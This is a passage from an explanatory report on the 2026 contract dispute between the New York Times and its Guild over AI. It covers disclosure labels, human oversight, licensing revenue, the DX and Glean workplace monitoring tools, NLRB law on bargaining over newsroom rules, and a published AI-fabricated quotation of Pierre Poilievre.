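None of these studies tested the Times or its subscribers. Toff and Simon used an invented outlet called Intelligent Press, and Prajod and colleagues also used a fictional one. People who have never heard of a publisher have little to go on except the label. Times subscribers pay for the paper and have years of experience with it, which could protect the Times from losing trust. Two of the people Prajod and colleagues interviewed said they cared more about who was disclosing than about what the label disclosed. The second Trusting News experiment, which found little or no loss of trust, named two real outlets, Swiss Info and USA Today. But it also covered milder uses of AI and linked to each outlet's AI policy, so it is unclear how much the familiar names helped.

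Other results suggest that the Times has more to lose than most. In Toff and Simon's study, trust fell most among people who already trusted the news most, since those who distrusted it had no trust to lose. It fell only among people who knew more about how journalists work. Trusting News found much the same in its first experiment. Neither group of researchers measured Times subscribers, but people who pay for such a newspaper are probably more trusting and better informed than most. The detailed labels also helped most among people who trusted the news, so the readers whose trust is easiest to lose may also be the easiest to reassure.

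The experiments also differ from the Preston case because they tested what happens when an outlet tells readers about AI use upfront. Times readers learned about Preston's use nearly three months after the review ran, from a note that also admitted to copying. That probably did at least as much damage as an upfront label would have, but the studies didn't test it, and their design couldn't have separated the effect of the AI from the effect of the plagiarism. They also didn't follow people long enough to see whether anyone canceled a subscription. The Guild's claim about trust is plausible for the Times. The best guess is that a single labeled article has a small effect, and there is no good estimate for a scandal.

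The same research supports an argument for the Guild's position that doesn't appear in the published passages of the letter. Toff and Simon point out that outlets lose trust when they disclose their AI use, and so have less incentive to be open about it. More than 80% of their participants still wanted news organizations to tell them when AI was used. An editor who can decide case by case what counts as "substantial" use will therefore always have a commercial reason to call a use minor, at least when discovery seems unlikely. Lacey argued for flexibility because the technology is changing quickly, but this incentive would exist even if it weren't.

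## The contract talks over AI

The Times Guild had been trading AI proposals with management for about three months when it sent its letter. It made its first proposal in January, and management returned it with every line struck out.

### From the first offer to December 2026

Management presented the first offer in October 2025, almost five months before the old contract expired. The previous renewal, in 2022, had become an ugly public fight. According to Axios, the company told the Guild in January that the offer contained the strongest economic package it had ever put in a first proposal. The Guild responded that month, and regular bargaining sessions began.

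AI was one of the Guild's five priorities, along with pay, health care, hybrid work and keeping union work inside the union. The last was largely about The Athletic, a sports site that the Times bought in 2022 and whose journalists are outside the unit. After the first January session, Lacey and Ryan told staff that the Guild would not accept any contract that left those journalists out, according to Fox Business' *NewsGuild battles New York Times over hybrid work*. If that was the Guild's firm position, agreement on AI alone would not have produced a contract.

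The Guild and management exchanged AI proposals several times that winter. Aronow told The NewsGuild that the Guild presented its proposal at the first session, and that management returned it at the second, fully struck out and replaced with wording from the Times Tech Guild's contract that would set up a committee to discuss AI. The Guild already had such a committee, and Aronow co-chaired it. The Guild replied with nearly the same proposal, plus a version of the committee wording, and management struck that out too.

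In February, management offered to accept the Guild's proposal on disability accommodations if the Guild accepted a single paragraph on AI that would again create a committee, TheWrap's *AI Emerges as Flashpoint in New York Times Union Talks* reported. The Guild told members that the company was holding accommodations "hostage". The Times answered that the union had asked for the Tech Guild's wording on accommodations, so it should accept the Tech Guild's wording on AI too. That is a decent debating point but a poor reason to adopt the clause, because a procedure for handling accommodation requests suits almost any workplace, whereas software engineers don't have bylines or write the articles that the Guild wants labeled. The two sides had settled accommodations by 7 April, but AI was still unresolved.

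The contract expired on Saturday 28 February. The media newsletter Breaker reported that management's "ticking time bomb offer" lapsed the same day and that some Guild members were frustrated with the lack of progress. In May, a Times spokesperson said that a fair proposal had been on the table since October. Either the lapsed offer was separate from that proposal, or some of the October terms remained available after the deadline.

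Under US labor law, an employer generally has to keep most existing pay and working conditions in place while it bargains over a new contract, so the staff still had terms of employment after their contract expired in February. The Guild was probably freer to strike after that, because a union's promise not to strike usually ends with the contract.

The Guild chose smaller protests. Members emailed executives en masse in March and brought newspapers stenciled with a demand for "real A.I. guardrails" to a company meeting on 16 April. At the 27 April bargaining session, management rejected or altered most of the Guild's AI proposals, Aronow told CJR. On 20 May, more than 100 employees rallied outside the Times building. Raoul Anchondo, a staff editor on the bargaining committee, said that near-weekly sessions had achieved little and that the company's offer of 3% a year amounted to a pay cut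 (Labrie, 2026, *After Nearly Three Months Since Their Last Contract Expired*). The company blamed the Guild, and its spokesperson said it had waited 225 days for a response on wages (Fox News, *New York Times staffers rally outside headquarters demanding fair contract, AI protections*). Both complaints may be accurate, since the two sides could have met every week and spent the time on subjects other than wages.

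At a July session, management told the Guild that it would test AI-written summaries on the paper's search page. Talks resumed in August with the AI clauses unresolved, according to The Next Web's *The New York Times is testing AI summaries on readers*. On 17 September, Guild members handed out fliers to guests arriving at the paper's 175th anniversary gala while a truck displayed their messages on a digital billboard (Katz, 2026, *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala*). Later that month, the union still named health care costs and AI as sticking points (Phillips, 2026, *Picket Sign of the Week*).

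There was no public sign of a settlement or a strike vote by early December 2026, nine months after the contract expired. The NewsGuild of New York's *Front Page Archives* (2026), which collects the local's announcements through 17 November, includes new contracts at ProPublica, Forbes, TIME and Sports Illustrated, but none for the Times Guild.

### Human oversight

The Guild wants the contract to require human oversight of any use of AI. This would change little for most newsroom work. The handbook already requires oversight in nearly the same words, and a reporter who uses software to transcribe an interview already has to check the quotations.

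The clause matters where nobody can check the output before readers see it. An editor can read an article before it goes online, but not an answer that software writes when a reader types a question. Tani (2026), in *New York Times tests out AI-generated search summaries*, concluded that the clause would make the new search tool impractical. The words "any use" are important because a clause limited to articles would not cover the search page, and the Guild would probably regard that as a large loophole.

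This proposal was among those that management struck down or altered on 27 April, though CJR's account doesn't make clear which. In a February memo to staff, Lacey and Ryan had described a softer alternative, in which the company gave assurances that its AI use "would be informed by" its current guidelines but could revise them. If the contract used those words, the Guild would find it hard to win a grievance, because the company could depart from a guideline and still say truthfully that the guideline had informed its decision.

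### Disclosure and bylines

The January proposal would have required the Times to disclose AI use in stories. Aronow said in March that the Guild wanted the paper to disclose how it used AI in the reporting process, including when AI had generated text. A clause covering all AI use would require a label on an investigation that used AI to search a million documents, and perhaps on an article whose headline a model had suggested. Editors would have far fewer labels to write if the clause covered only generated text, but they would still have to decide whether a heavily reworked paragraph counted. In either case, reporters and editors would need to keep some record of the AI they had used so they would know what to label.

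Management rejected the January text, and by 7 April, according to Aronow, it had struck down most of the Guild's AI requests, including this one. State law may settle part of the question. In June 2026 the New York legislature passed the NY FAIR News Act and sent it to Governor Kathy Hochul. The act would require clear disclaimers on published content that AI had "substantially or wholly" generated. It would take that decision away from the company, but it uses the same vague word, "substantially", as the Times's handbook.

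The Guild also wants reporters to be able to remove their bylines. According to TheWrap, this right would apply if the Times failed to disclose AI use in a story. According to CJR, it would apply if AI was used in a piece without the reporter's knowledge. If an editor had a model rewrite the top of an article and labeled the AI use properly but didn't tell the reporter, the reporter could withdraw the byline under CJR's version but not under TheWrap's.

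The main attraction of either right is that a reporter could use it quickly. A grievance can take months, but a reporter can ask for a byline to be removed the same afternoon, and colleagues and some readers will notice. The right is only useful to a reporter who knows what happened, so it would also need some duty to notify reporters. It also wouldn't stop publication. Management appears not to have accepted any version of it.

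### Performance reviews and digital replicas

The Guild wants protection against the use of AI in performance reviews. This is different from demanding that the company not judge people by how much they use AI, a point on which Axios corrected its article. The concern is with managers who let software do part of the judging, for example by having a model summarize a reporter's year or rank a desk by output. A contract clause could ban this, or require managers to make the assessment themselves and disclose any software involved.

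People with direct knowledge of the talks told CJR that management had proposed provisions addressing the Guild's concerns about AI in reviews, though they gave no wording. But in February, Fox Business reported, management had rejected another Guild request to tell employees which desk heads, senior editors and human resources staff had contributed to their evaluations. Employees who don't know which people influenced their ratings would struggle to find out whether a program did. The local's later complaint about AI monitoring of Tech Guild members made the subject more pressing.

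The Guild got the most from management on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's image, voice or likeness. Aronow had said he didn't want to see "an AI-generated robot Isaac talking about sudoku tips". In February, management proposed a guarantee that the Times would not create a replica of a member without that person's consent. Aronow said the company had offered a broader standard than the Guild's.

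The clause would require the company to ask columnists before using a clone of their voice to read their articles aloud, for example. The published summaries leave some details open, such as whether consent would last after an employee left. The terms "image, voice or likeness" also don't obviously cover prose, so the clause might not apply to a model trained to write in a particular critic's style. For a newspaper writer, that could be the more realistic threat. ProPublica's management promised its staff that it would not use AI to make replicas of employees' work, which sounds broader.

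### A share of the licensing revenue

The Guild's existing contract gives writers a percentage when the Times licenses their articles to another publication. Aronow gave the example of an article that runs in Brazil. But he said writers get nothing if the company licenses its whole archive to an AI developer.

In January the Guild asked for a fund that would pay out 25% of the net revenue from licensing content to AI companies. By August the figure was 22.5% of licensing deals for AI training. If the Times netted $20 million a year from such deals, an amount chosen for easy arithmetic, and 1,500 Guild members shared the fund equally, the fund would pay out 0.225 × $20 million = $4.5 million a year, or $3,000 a member. Each additional $1 million of revenue would add $150 a member.

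The definitions of "net" and "for training" would matter more than the cut from 25% to 22.5%:

| Assumption, starting from $20 million a year | Pool | Per member |
|---|---|---|
| 22.5%, all of it net training revenue | $4.5 million | $3,000 |
| 25%, as in the January proposal | $5 million | $3,333 |
| 22.5%, but only half the revenue is for training | $2.25 million | $1,500 |
| 22.5%, after the company deducts $5 million in costs | $3.375 million | $2,250 |

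An AI company may pay both to train a model on articles and to show passages to its users. If the Guild's contract covered only payments for training, the Times would have a reason to assign more of the price to display. The Guild would need the right to inspect the deals, or at least to have an accountant do so. A settlement of the paper's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft could raise the same problem, since the parties would have to decide how much of it was payment for a license.

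For someone earning $100,000, $3,000 equals a 3% annual raise. The raise is worth more in the long run because it stays in the salary and later raises build on it, while the licensing money would stop when the deals ended.

Management has refused to share the revenue. According to Aronow, it struck out the payment but kept a passage letting it sell the work for AI training. Lacey replied to The NewsGuild that Times journalists are among the highest paid in the industry and that their salaries already reward them for the company's success. Lacey also said that licensing income has long helped pay for the newsroom, which has added hundreds of jobs in recent years.

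This is a reasonable defense of the company's pay in general, but it doesn't explain why AI licenses should be treated differently from syndication deals. The Times already pays writers a share of those, with the same salaries and newsroom budget. A better argument for management would be that syndication involves a particular article with a known author, while an archive contains decades of work by people who have retired, died or never belonged to the Guild. An equal split among current members would pay a games editor hired last year for articles that someone else wrote in 1985. The Guild could answer that a rough share is fairer than none, and that the company isn't offering to pay the retired writers either.

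The company may have refused because it worries about what the share would cost if AI licensing grew into a much larger business. The pool's current cost alone probably doesn't explain the refusal, since on the assumed figures it would take about 1% of the company's profits, which Labrie puts at more than $431 million for 2025.

### The art-production cuts

None of these demands would directly prevent AI from replacing staff. Aronow said the Guild hadn't asked for new language on this because its contract already had strong clauses on automation and subcontracting, which would protect members "if they try to automate us out of a job".

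An earlier dispute suggests this confidence may be too high. In May 2024, while the old contract was in force, the Times announced it would cut nine of the 16 positions in its art-production department, whose staff prepare photographs and other images for print. The Guild called this "a troubling instance of our members being replaced by technology" in a memo quoted in TheWrap's *New York Times Union Urges Management to Reconsider 9 Art Department Cuts*. The department already used the technology, an automatic image-correction program called Claro, but the union said its use was optional and a person oversaw the final product.

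Charlie Stadtlander, a spokesman for The Times, said that the company was making photo toning and color correction more efficient with standard tools that had been in use for years, and that the changes were "not related to The Times's AI efforts". The company offered the nine employees voluntary buyouts.

The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as AI. Claro's maker advertises "Applied AI image intelligence", so the union had grounds for calling Claro AI. The Times's statement was about its own AI projects, which in 2024 were mostly generative tools, and Claro may well have had nothing to do with those. TheWrap noted that the Times did not deny a link between the cuts and Claro. The evidence supports the claim that automation reduced the need for these jobs, whether or not the software counts as AI.

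A contract clause limited to generative AI would probably not cover a program that adjusts the color of a photograph. The company offered buyouts, so it could seek to shrink the department without forcing anyone out, and protections against layoffs may do little to prevent that.

### Whether a contract would freeze the rules

Management wants AI rules to stay in a policy rather than the contract because AI and its uses are changing quickly. A rule written into a multiyear contract now might stop making sense long before the contract expired. Tyson Evans, ProPublica's chief product and brand officer and a former Times employee, made the same argument to CJR in April, saying it was "just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up" to make commitments in a multiyear contract.

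Management has understated the point about duration. Most terms of an expired contract stay in place while the parties negotiate a successor, so an unwanted AI clause could outlast the contract by many months. By December, the Guild's contract had been expired for nine months with no replacement.

The weaker part of the argument is the inference that contract rules will be bad because AI is changing rapidly. Some rules age much better than others. A clause listing approved products would be out of date within a year, but a clause requiring a person to check text before publication doesn't mention any particular technology. The company would find that requirement a burden only if it wanted to publish unchecked text, which is what the Guild wants to prevent.

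Management can respond that models may become so reliable that checking every sentence of a routine summary would take a lot of time and catch almost no errors. A rule that was sensible in 2026 could then be wasteful in 2029. This is possible, but the Guild's members have a fair claim to a say in when the paper should stop checking, because their names and reputations are attached to the journalism.

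Management has also accepted one multiyear AI restriction. It promised not to replicate its journalists without consent, even though voice and video imitation has been changing as fast as the rest of the field. Presumably it had no plans to replicate them and gave up little, which suggests that it objects less to AI clauses in general than to clauses that would limit what it might want to do. At the end of July, three months after Evans's remarks, ProPublica agreed to a contract that mandates transparency about AI.

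Jim Luttrell, the senior editor who chairs the Guild unit, told Fox News in May that management agreed with the Guild about what the protections should be but didn't want to "put it in a contract." The Guild argues that management can change or ignore its own policy and nobody outside the company can stop it. It also expects that the company will sooner or later have a reason to do so, such as lower costs or a product that competitors already offer, and that the policy would then fail when staff needed it. After the search test became public, Luttrell went further and told Tani that the policies were "meaningless".

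That is an overstatement. The Times dropped Preston for violating its standards, so those standards give readers some protection against careless writers. Breaking a published promise also does a newspaper some harm. But the Guild is right that a policy offers little protection against the company's own decisions. The July announcement showed that management wanted to do at least one thing the union thought the policy ruled out.

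If Luttrell is right that the two sides agree on the rules, they mainly disagree about who should decide when a rule must be set aside. Management thinks it should decide, because it is responsible for the business and can act quickly. The Guild wants a right to refuse, or at least an arbitrator. More evidence about how fast AI is improving won't settle this, since faster progress makes both fixed rules and unchecked discretion riskier.

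Aronow said that one of management's February counterproposals contained a waiver, though its negotiators "would not admit it was a waiver". He did not say what the union would have waived. In labor contracts, the term usually means that a union gives up its right to bargain over a subject while the contract lasts. A waiver of that kind could have left the Guild worse off than having no AI clause, because it would have let the Times introduce AI tools that affected working conditions without the negotiations that might otherwise be required.

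### Possible compromises

Management has offered a joint committee as a compromise. It lets staff raise problems early, and its members may learn things that never come up in bargaining. But the existing committee has not satisfied the Guild, and Aronow said Tech Guild colleagues had warned that the wording wasn't enough unless it required the union's agreement and was strictly enforced. A committee could have real power if, for example, the company needed its approval to depart from the oversight rule. Management would then have much of the flexibility it asked for, but couldn't use it on its own.

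A **reopener clause** lets the parties renegotiate one subject on a set date, or after a set event, while the rest of the contract stays in force. Unions and employers have long used them for wages. Reopening the AI terms every 12 months would address most of the worry about frozen rules, if the two sides could agree on what happens when the new talks fail. The union could keep the old rule by refusing to compromise if that rule stayed in force, and management could get rid of it the same way if it lapsed. Letting an arbitrator choose between the two sides' final proposals would avoid both problems, but many employers dislike giving an outsider that power. It is unclear whether either side at the Times has suggested a reopener.

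A **notice period** requires less of management. Contracts at some McClatchy newspapers require advance notice of major technological changes, and unions there have filed grievances accusing the company of ignoring that requirement. Notice gives a union time to ask questions, propose limits and warn its members, but not the power to stop a change. The Times told the Guild about the search test at the bargaining table, which angered the union, and the test went ahead.

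Notice of new AI tools would be more useful with a fast way to settle disputes. According to Fox Business, the Guild has already asked the Times to give 30 days' notice whenever it creates a new job and to send disagreements over whether the job belongs in the union to expedited arbitration. The same procedure could work for AI tools. Management would announce a tool and its purpose, the Guild would have 30 days to object that the tool broke an agreed principle, and an arbitrator would rule within weeks. The company could still adopt most new technology quickly, but it would have to accept that it might lose some disputes.

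## The legal charges over withheld information and AI monitoring

On 21 May 2026, the day after the rally outside the Times building, the NewsGuild of New York filed two grievances and an unfair labor practice charge on behalf of the Times Tech Guild. The grievances accused managers of using AI tools to monitor technology workers. The charge accused the Times of refusing to tell the union how the company used AI, and the NewsGuild filed a separate charge with the same complaint on behalf of the Times Guild. With these filings, the union tried to enforce obligations the company already had, whereas the Guild's AI proposals would bind the Times only if management agreed to them.

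Of the units, only the Tech Guild had a contract in force. It ratified its first contract on 19 December 2024, according to the timeline in its *Let’s build the future of journalism together*. The local announced that contract's three-year term in *NY NewsGuild, NY Times Reach Tentative Deal on Historic First Tech Contract* (2024). The Times Guild's contract had expired in February, and an employer's promise to arbitrate usually doesn't cover disputes that arise after expiry. A charge under federal law was therefore the Times Guild's main legal option.

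### The requests and the Times's answer

The Tech Guild and the local first asked for information on 26 March, four days before the Times put the editors' note on Preston's review, so the request was probably not a reaction to that case. According to NewsGuild of NY, they wanted to know how the company was using AI and had used it in the past, what further uses it was planning or considering, and how this affected employees and their workflow. They asked again on 22 April and sent a final notice on 6 May. The charge came eight weeks after the first request.

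The local calls this a refusal, which the Times disputes. Spokesperson Danielle Rhoades Ha told Mia Sato of The Verge that the company disagreed with how the grievances characterized its conduct and would respond through its "normal contractual process". She said it would answer the information request "in due course", as it had answered more than 80 others from the Guild in recent years (Sato, 2026, *The AI fight brewing inside The New York Times*).

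An employer can break the law by unreasonably delaying its answer to a union's information request, even if it never refuses. Whether a delay is unreasonable depends partly on how much the union asked for. In less than eight weeks, the Times should have been able to list the AI tools that managers were using on Tech Guild members. An account of every past and contemplated use of AI could fairly take longer, but the company could have sent the list first. Its record of answering 80 requests is some evidence of good faith, though it doesn't show how long the answers took.

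The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) lists the Tech Guild's charge under *The New York Times Company* (2026), and the only allegation is refusal to furnish information. The Times Guild's charge is harder to identify. The local filed another charge against the company on 19 May, for which the NLRB's docket lists allegations of bad-faith bargaining and coercive rules. The docket does not name a unit or mention AI. That charge may concern a different dispute, because the board has a separate category for withheld information and the docket does not list it.

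No ruling or settlement in any of these cases had become public by early December 2026. Such cases are often slow. If the board's staff find merit in a charge and the parties don't settle, the case goes to an administrative law judge, then to the board's members and perhaps to a federal appeals court. An earlier charge against the Times over refused information, dated 10 October 2024 (NLRB, 2024), was still open in March 2026.

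If the union wins, the board can order the Times to hand over the information and post a notice to employees, but it can't fine the company, so an employer risks little by delaying. The Times Guild wants the information for its contract talks, and an order that came after it had signed a contract would be of little use.

### What DX and Glean measure

The local's announcement didn't name the monitoring tools, but Sato identified them as DX and Glean. DX is a commercial product that tracks engineers' output, efficiency and use of generative AI. Benjamin Harnett, a software engineer who chairs the Tech Guild's generative AI committee, said the Times had introduced it as a way to improve developers' working experience and to measure the company as a whole. He said managers began applying its benchmarks to individuals in the months before the grievances.

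Harnett said that managers were reading DX figures to people facing discipline. In his example, a manager tells an engineer that one pull request a week is 25% below the industry standard. A pull request is a set of code changes that a programmer submits for colleagues to review. Taken literally, the example implies a standard of about 1.3 a week, so the engineer is short by one pull request every three weeks.

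The count also doesn't measure what the changes do. An engineer might spend a month finding a fault in the payment system and submit a single pull request to fix it, while a colleague submits twenty that reword buttons. Harnett called the benchmarks a "de facto quota" and compared them to an arbitrary story quota for journalists. A manager could still reasonably use a low count as a reason to ask what someone has been working on, but it is much less defensible as evidence of misconduct or poor work.

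Glean, the assistant management was also promoting in the newsroom, searches internal documents, code repositories and email and answers questions about them. Although monitoring isn't its main purpose, Harnett pointed out that a manager could ask it about one employee's contributions, and that it might draw on that person's drafts and comments. The Tech Guild also told Sato that the style and format of recent disciplinary notices suggested managers had used Glean to write them. This is weak evidence, because personnel notices were formulaic long before chatbots. If managers did use Glean for this, it would be worrying, since Harnett said it makes things up.

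Nearly all of this comes from the union. The Times didn't answer Sato's specific questions about how it uses the two tools.

The union says this use of the tools broke several parts of the contract, including its terms on privacy and monitoring, job descriptions, and notifying employees and bargaining with them. The strength of the grievances depends on the exact wording of those terms, which the local didn't quote in its announcement. The contract also requires "just cause" for discipline, which roughly means that the company needs a fair reason and a fair procedure. If the Times disciplined someone over a DX benchmark, that person could argue that the number was not evidence about their work, even if the company was entitled to collect it.

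The contract's AI clause seems to give the union much less to enforce. It creates a committee "to discuss the potential impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence", which must meet twice a year if the union asks, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*. Managers could deploy a monitoring tool and still comply with that part by attending the meeting. Management had offered the Times Guild the same wording.

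### The duty to bargain and the duty to inform

An employer must bargain in good faith over pay, hours and "other terms and conditions of employment". It has to meet the union and make a real effort to reach agreement, but neither side has to give way, so the Times can lawfully reject the Guild's licensing fund at every session.

The board and the courts call the subjects covered by this duty **mandatory**. An employer generally can't make changes on these subjects until it reaches an agreement or a genuine deadlock with the union. Other subjects are **permissive**, and the employer can decide them alone. They include decisions about the basic direction of the business, such as what to produce. Either side may raise permissive subjects in negotiations, but neither may hold up the whole contract over them.

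An employer's duty to supply information follows from its duty to bargain, since a union can't negotiate sensibly, or decide whether to file a grievance, without knowing what the employer is doing. In the leading case, *NLRB v. Acme Industrial* (1967), a union had found that machinery was leaving a plant and asked where it was going. The Supreme Court held that the employer had to answer if the information was probably relevant and would help the union carry out its duties.

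That standard is easy to meet, and the Tech Guild's request about tools used on its own members should meet it. The request about plans the company was only considering is weaker, because some of them may never affect anyone. If the Times Guild has asked for the terms of AI licensing deals, it has a good argument that it needs them to negotiate a share of the revenue. The Times might reply that those terms are confidential, but an employer with a real confidentiality concern normally has to discuss a compromise, such as giving totals without customers' names.

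It is less certain that the Times must bargain, or supply information, about using AI to produce journalism. NewsGuild states as settled law that using AI to do union members' work is a mandatory subject of bargaining. The best precedent for this is *Fibreboard*, a 1964 Supreme Court case in which an employer had to bargain before giving its maintenance workers' jobs to a contractor. But in a concurring opinion, Justice Potter Stewart listed investment in labor-saving machinery among the decisions that employers could make alone. A model that writes summaries can be compared to the contractor because it does the same work that an editor did, which favors the union, but the company can also compare it to labor-saving machinery. The board could reasonably rule for either side.

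### The Pottstown Mercury's code of ethics

Journalists can lose their jobs for breaking the Times's rules on how they may use AI, but those rules also protect the newspaper's accuracy and honesty. The closest precedent is a dispute over gifts and outside activities at the Pottstown Mercury, a small newspaper near Philadelphia.

The Mercury's publisher posted a code of ethics in April 1974, citing Watergate and "deteriorating integrity" at other newspapers. The code told employees to accept nothing of value and to avoid second jobs, political involvement and community service that compromised their integrity. Until then, staff had freely accepted complimentary tickets, some of which the editor handed out. The publisher expected the union to object but considered ethical standards his to set. In May he began issuing warnings. In June the Philadelphia local of the Newspaper Guild, as the NewsGuild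 was then called, demanded negotiations, but he refused.

In 1977 the board decided that the publisher could write the ethical rules alone but had to bargain over the penalties for breaking them. The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit rejected this compromise in *Newspaper Guild of Greater Philadelphia, Local 10 v. National Labor Relations Board* (1980). The judges couldn't see how anyone would negotiate the punishment for an offense without discussing the offense, so they concluded that a rule and its penalty had to be either both open to bargaining or both exempt.

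The court also rejected the newspaper's argument that the First Amendment gave it an absolute right to impose the rules, and the union's argument that every rule affecting working conditions was subject to bargaining. The judges held that a publisher needs some freedom to protect its editorial integrity, which they compared to a manufacturer's machinery. They sent the case back to the board to decide which rules qualified.

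The board set out its test in *Peerless Publications, Inc. (Pottstown Mercury)* (1987). It starts by presuming that an employer must bargain over any rule that affects terms and conditions of employment, which includes any rule that employees can be disciplined for breaking. A publisher can impose such a rule without bargaining first only if it meets three conditions:

1. The subject of the rule is the protection of the enterprise's core purposes, which for a newspaper include its editorial integrity.
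2. The rule is narrowly tailored to a legitimate and necessary objective, without being overly broad, vague or ambiguous.
3. The rule applies only to the employees it needs to cover.

The Mercury's code failed even though the NLRB assumed for the sake of argument that it met the first condition. The code applied to everyone, including maintenance and circulation workers. It didn't distinguish a bribe from a source from a baseball ticket, or a conflict of interest from an ordinary second job. Some provisions were nearly impossible to follow together. One allowed "no excuse for inaccuracies" and another required prompt corrections, so an employee who corrected an error would be admitting to breaking the first rule. The board also objected that the accompanying office rules let managers add more rules later.

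The board ordered The Mercury to withdraw the code, which was by then almost 13 years old. The paper also had to cancel two employees' warning letters and bargain if the union asked. It could write a new code without bargaining if the code was narrow and clear.

The test is probably still good law. No known later decision has overruled it, although only two of the three board members who decided the case endorsed the reasoning, and the third agreed only with the result. The current board is willing to revisit precedent. In August 2026 the Senate confirmed a third Republican member, which Law360's *NLRB Poised For Precedent Shift* predicted would lead to reversals of Biden-era decisions. The first reversal came in September, on discipline for workers' outbursts, according to Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts*. The Mercury decision is a less obvious target because it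 is much older and gives publishers an exception that other employers lack. A board that favored employers would have more reason to widen that exception than to abolish it.

### A ban on AI-written copy

No known ruling applies this test to an AI rule, so any application to the Times is a prediction. Suppose the company announced that reporters, critics and news editors may not submit AI-generated text as their own work, and that it may discipline anyone who does.

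The penalty triggers the presumption in favor of bargaining, but the Times would have a strong case for the exception because the rule directly concerns whether readers can believe a byline and covers only people who produce journalism. The rule's weak point is the word "written", since the Times would need to say whether the ban covered a translation or a paragraph that a model had tightened. If it defined those cases, it could probably impose the rule without bargaining first.

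The same ban would be hard to defend if the Times applied it to the whole Times Guild unit, including advertising staff. A sales representative who asks a chatbot to draft an email to a client doesn't endanger the paper's editorial integrity. The Mercury made much the same mistake when it applied its code to circulation workers.

Some of the Times's existing rules might also fail this test. The words "significantly" in the staff guidance and "substantial" in the handbook are vague enough for the union to argue that the company has to bargain before it disciplines anyone under those rules. Management's wish to keep its AI rules flexible doesn't help, because the board counted the Mercury's open-ended power to add rules against that paper. Under this test, the Times may not be able to punish employees under rules that are both loosely worded and written by management alone.

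The Guild might not gain much from winning that argument. The Mercury's union got the code withdrawn, but the Times Guild mostly wants clearer and stronger AI rules. A union also normally has to file a charge within six months of learning about a change, so it is probably too late to challenge the February 2025 guidance itself. The Guild might still challenge a new rule, or an old rule newly used to discipline someone.

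The exception also poses a risk to the Guild in contract talks. If AI standards for published work belong to the publisher's editorial control, the Times could argue that the Guild's demand for labels on AI-assisted stories is permissive too. The Guild could then still propose labels, and management could agree to them, but the Guild couldn't lawfully hold up a contract to get them. The Guild's best reply is that undisclosed AI use affects the reputation of the employee whose name is on the story. That argument is stronger for the right to remove a byline than for a label on an unsigned item.

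### AI in performance reviews

The Guild wants the contract to restrict managers' use of AI analysis of employees' work in annual reviews. If the Times announced that managers may use it, the presumption would apply again, because reviews can affect raises, promotions and dismissals. The company would struggle to meet even the first condition, because readers' trust in an article doesn't depend on whether a person or a model summarized the reporter's work for the year.

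Management could cite Judge George MacKinnon, who wrote separately in the D.C. Circuit case that a newspaper must have "untrammeled authority to set standards of workmanship". But setting a standard is different from measuring whether someone meets it, so the Times might be free to demand accurate reporting and still have to bargain before using software to score reporters for accuracy. The argument is even weaker for the Tech Guild, because counting an engineer's pull requests has almost nothing to do with editorial integrity.

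The company has better arguments outside the Mercury case. Employers don't have to bargain over trivial changes, so the company could argue that managers have always counted output and DX only makes the counting faster. That would be hard to reconcile with Harnett's account, in which managers started comparing individuals with an outside benchmark and quoting the results in disciplinary meetings.

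The Times could also argue that the union gave up its right to bargain by signing a contract that lets managers evaluate employees. Under *Endurance Environmental Solutions*, a 2024 decision, the board accepts this defense only if the union waived the right clearly and unmistakably. A general clause about performance standards probably wouldn't cover AI monitoring. But the board's general counsel wants to overturn that decision, according to the law firm Benesch. Under the previous standard, an employer could make a change without bargaining if it fell within the scope of a contract clause, even if the clause didn't mention that specific change.

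The older standard would make loosely worded contracts riskier for unions. An arbitrator would still decide the Tech Guild's grievances by interpreting its contract. But the Times Guild has yet to sign its contract, and Aronow had already complained of a hidden waiver in one of management's AI proposals. If the board changes the standard, the Guild could lose its right to bargain over future tools because of a general sentence about management's right to adopt new technology.

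## A staff reporter's false quotation and the ban for freelancers

A week after the Guild sent its letter, the Times published a false quotation that Matina Stevis-Gridneff, its Canada bureau chief, had taken from an AI tool. She was a staff reporter, whereas in the earlier Preston case management could drop a freelancer and say he had broken its standards.

Her article was about Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, whose Liberal Party had just secured a majority in Parliament. Five opposition members, four of them Conservatives, had defected to the Liberals, according to the Associated Press (2026). The article falsely quoted the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, as saying in a March speech that if "these turncoats" had any integrity left, they should "resign their seats tonight and run in a by-election tomorrow".

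### How the error came to light

The article went online on 14 April and ran on page A7 of the printed paper, according to the blog post *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The Times dates it 15 April, which was probably the day it appeared in print. That day a reader named Iris replied on the social network Bluesky to Stevis-Gridneff's post about the article. Iris had looked up Poilievre's March speeches but couldn't find the remark, and asked where it came from. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after Iris's reply.

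The Canadian journalist Cyca (2026) gives the fullest account in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*. When Cyca asked the Times about the delay, a spokesperson answered that the reporter, Stevis-Gridneff, was not a regular user of Bluesky. That explains why Stevis-Gridneff missed the question, but it also suggests that nobody else at the Times checked the quotation in those two weeks.

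The corrected article quotes a speech that Poilievre gave in April, not March. In it, he said that when members of Parliament switch parties, "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out". The Times says in an editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, that the remark it originally quoted was a "summary of his views about Canadian politics that A.I. rendered as a quotation". It adds that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats in the April speech.

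As a summary of Poilievre's April speech, the false quotation was wrong about the proposal as well as the words. It has him telling defectors to resign at once and face the voters, while in the real quotation he wants voters to be able to force them out. The tool could have been summarizing something else he had said, since the note refers to his views in general and he may have called for resignations on another occasion.

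In its note, the Times holds only the reporter responsible: "The reporter should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned." That is true, but the paper's own AI principles also require editors to review any work that uses generative AI, and they include the sentence "We are always responsible for what we report, however the report is created", according to InPublishing's *NYT issues guidance on its A.I. principles*. The note doesn't mention an editor. The Guild's letter had objected to rules that put the burden on writers and editors.

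Editors can't recheck every quotation in an election story, and they normally trust a correspondent to know what a politician said. But that trust depends on the reporter having heard or read the words. An editor who knew that these words came from an AI tool would have had good reason to ask for the source, but the published rules didn't clearly require the reporter to disclose the tool's use.

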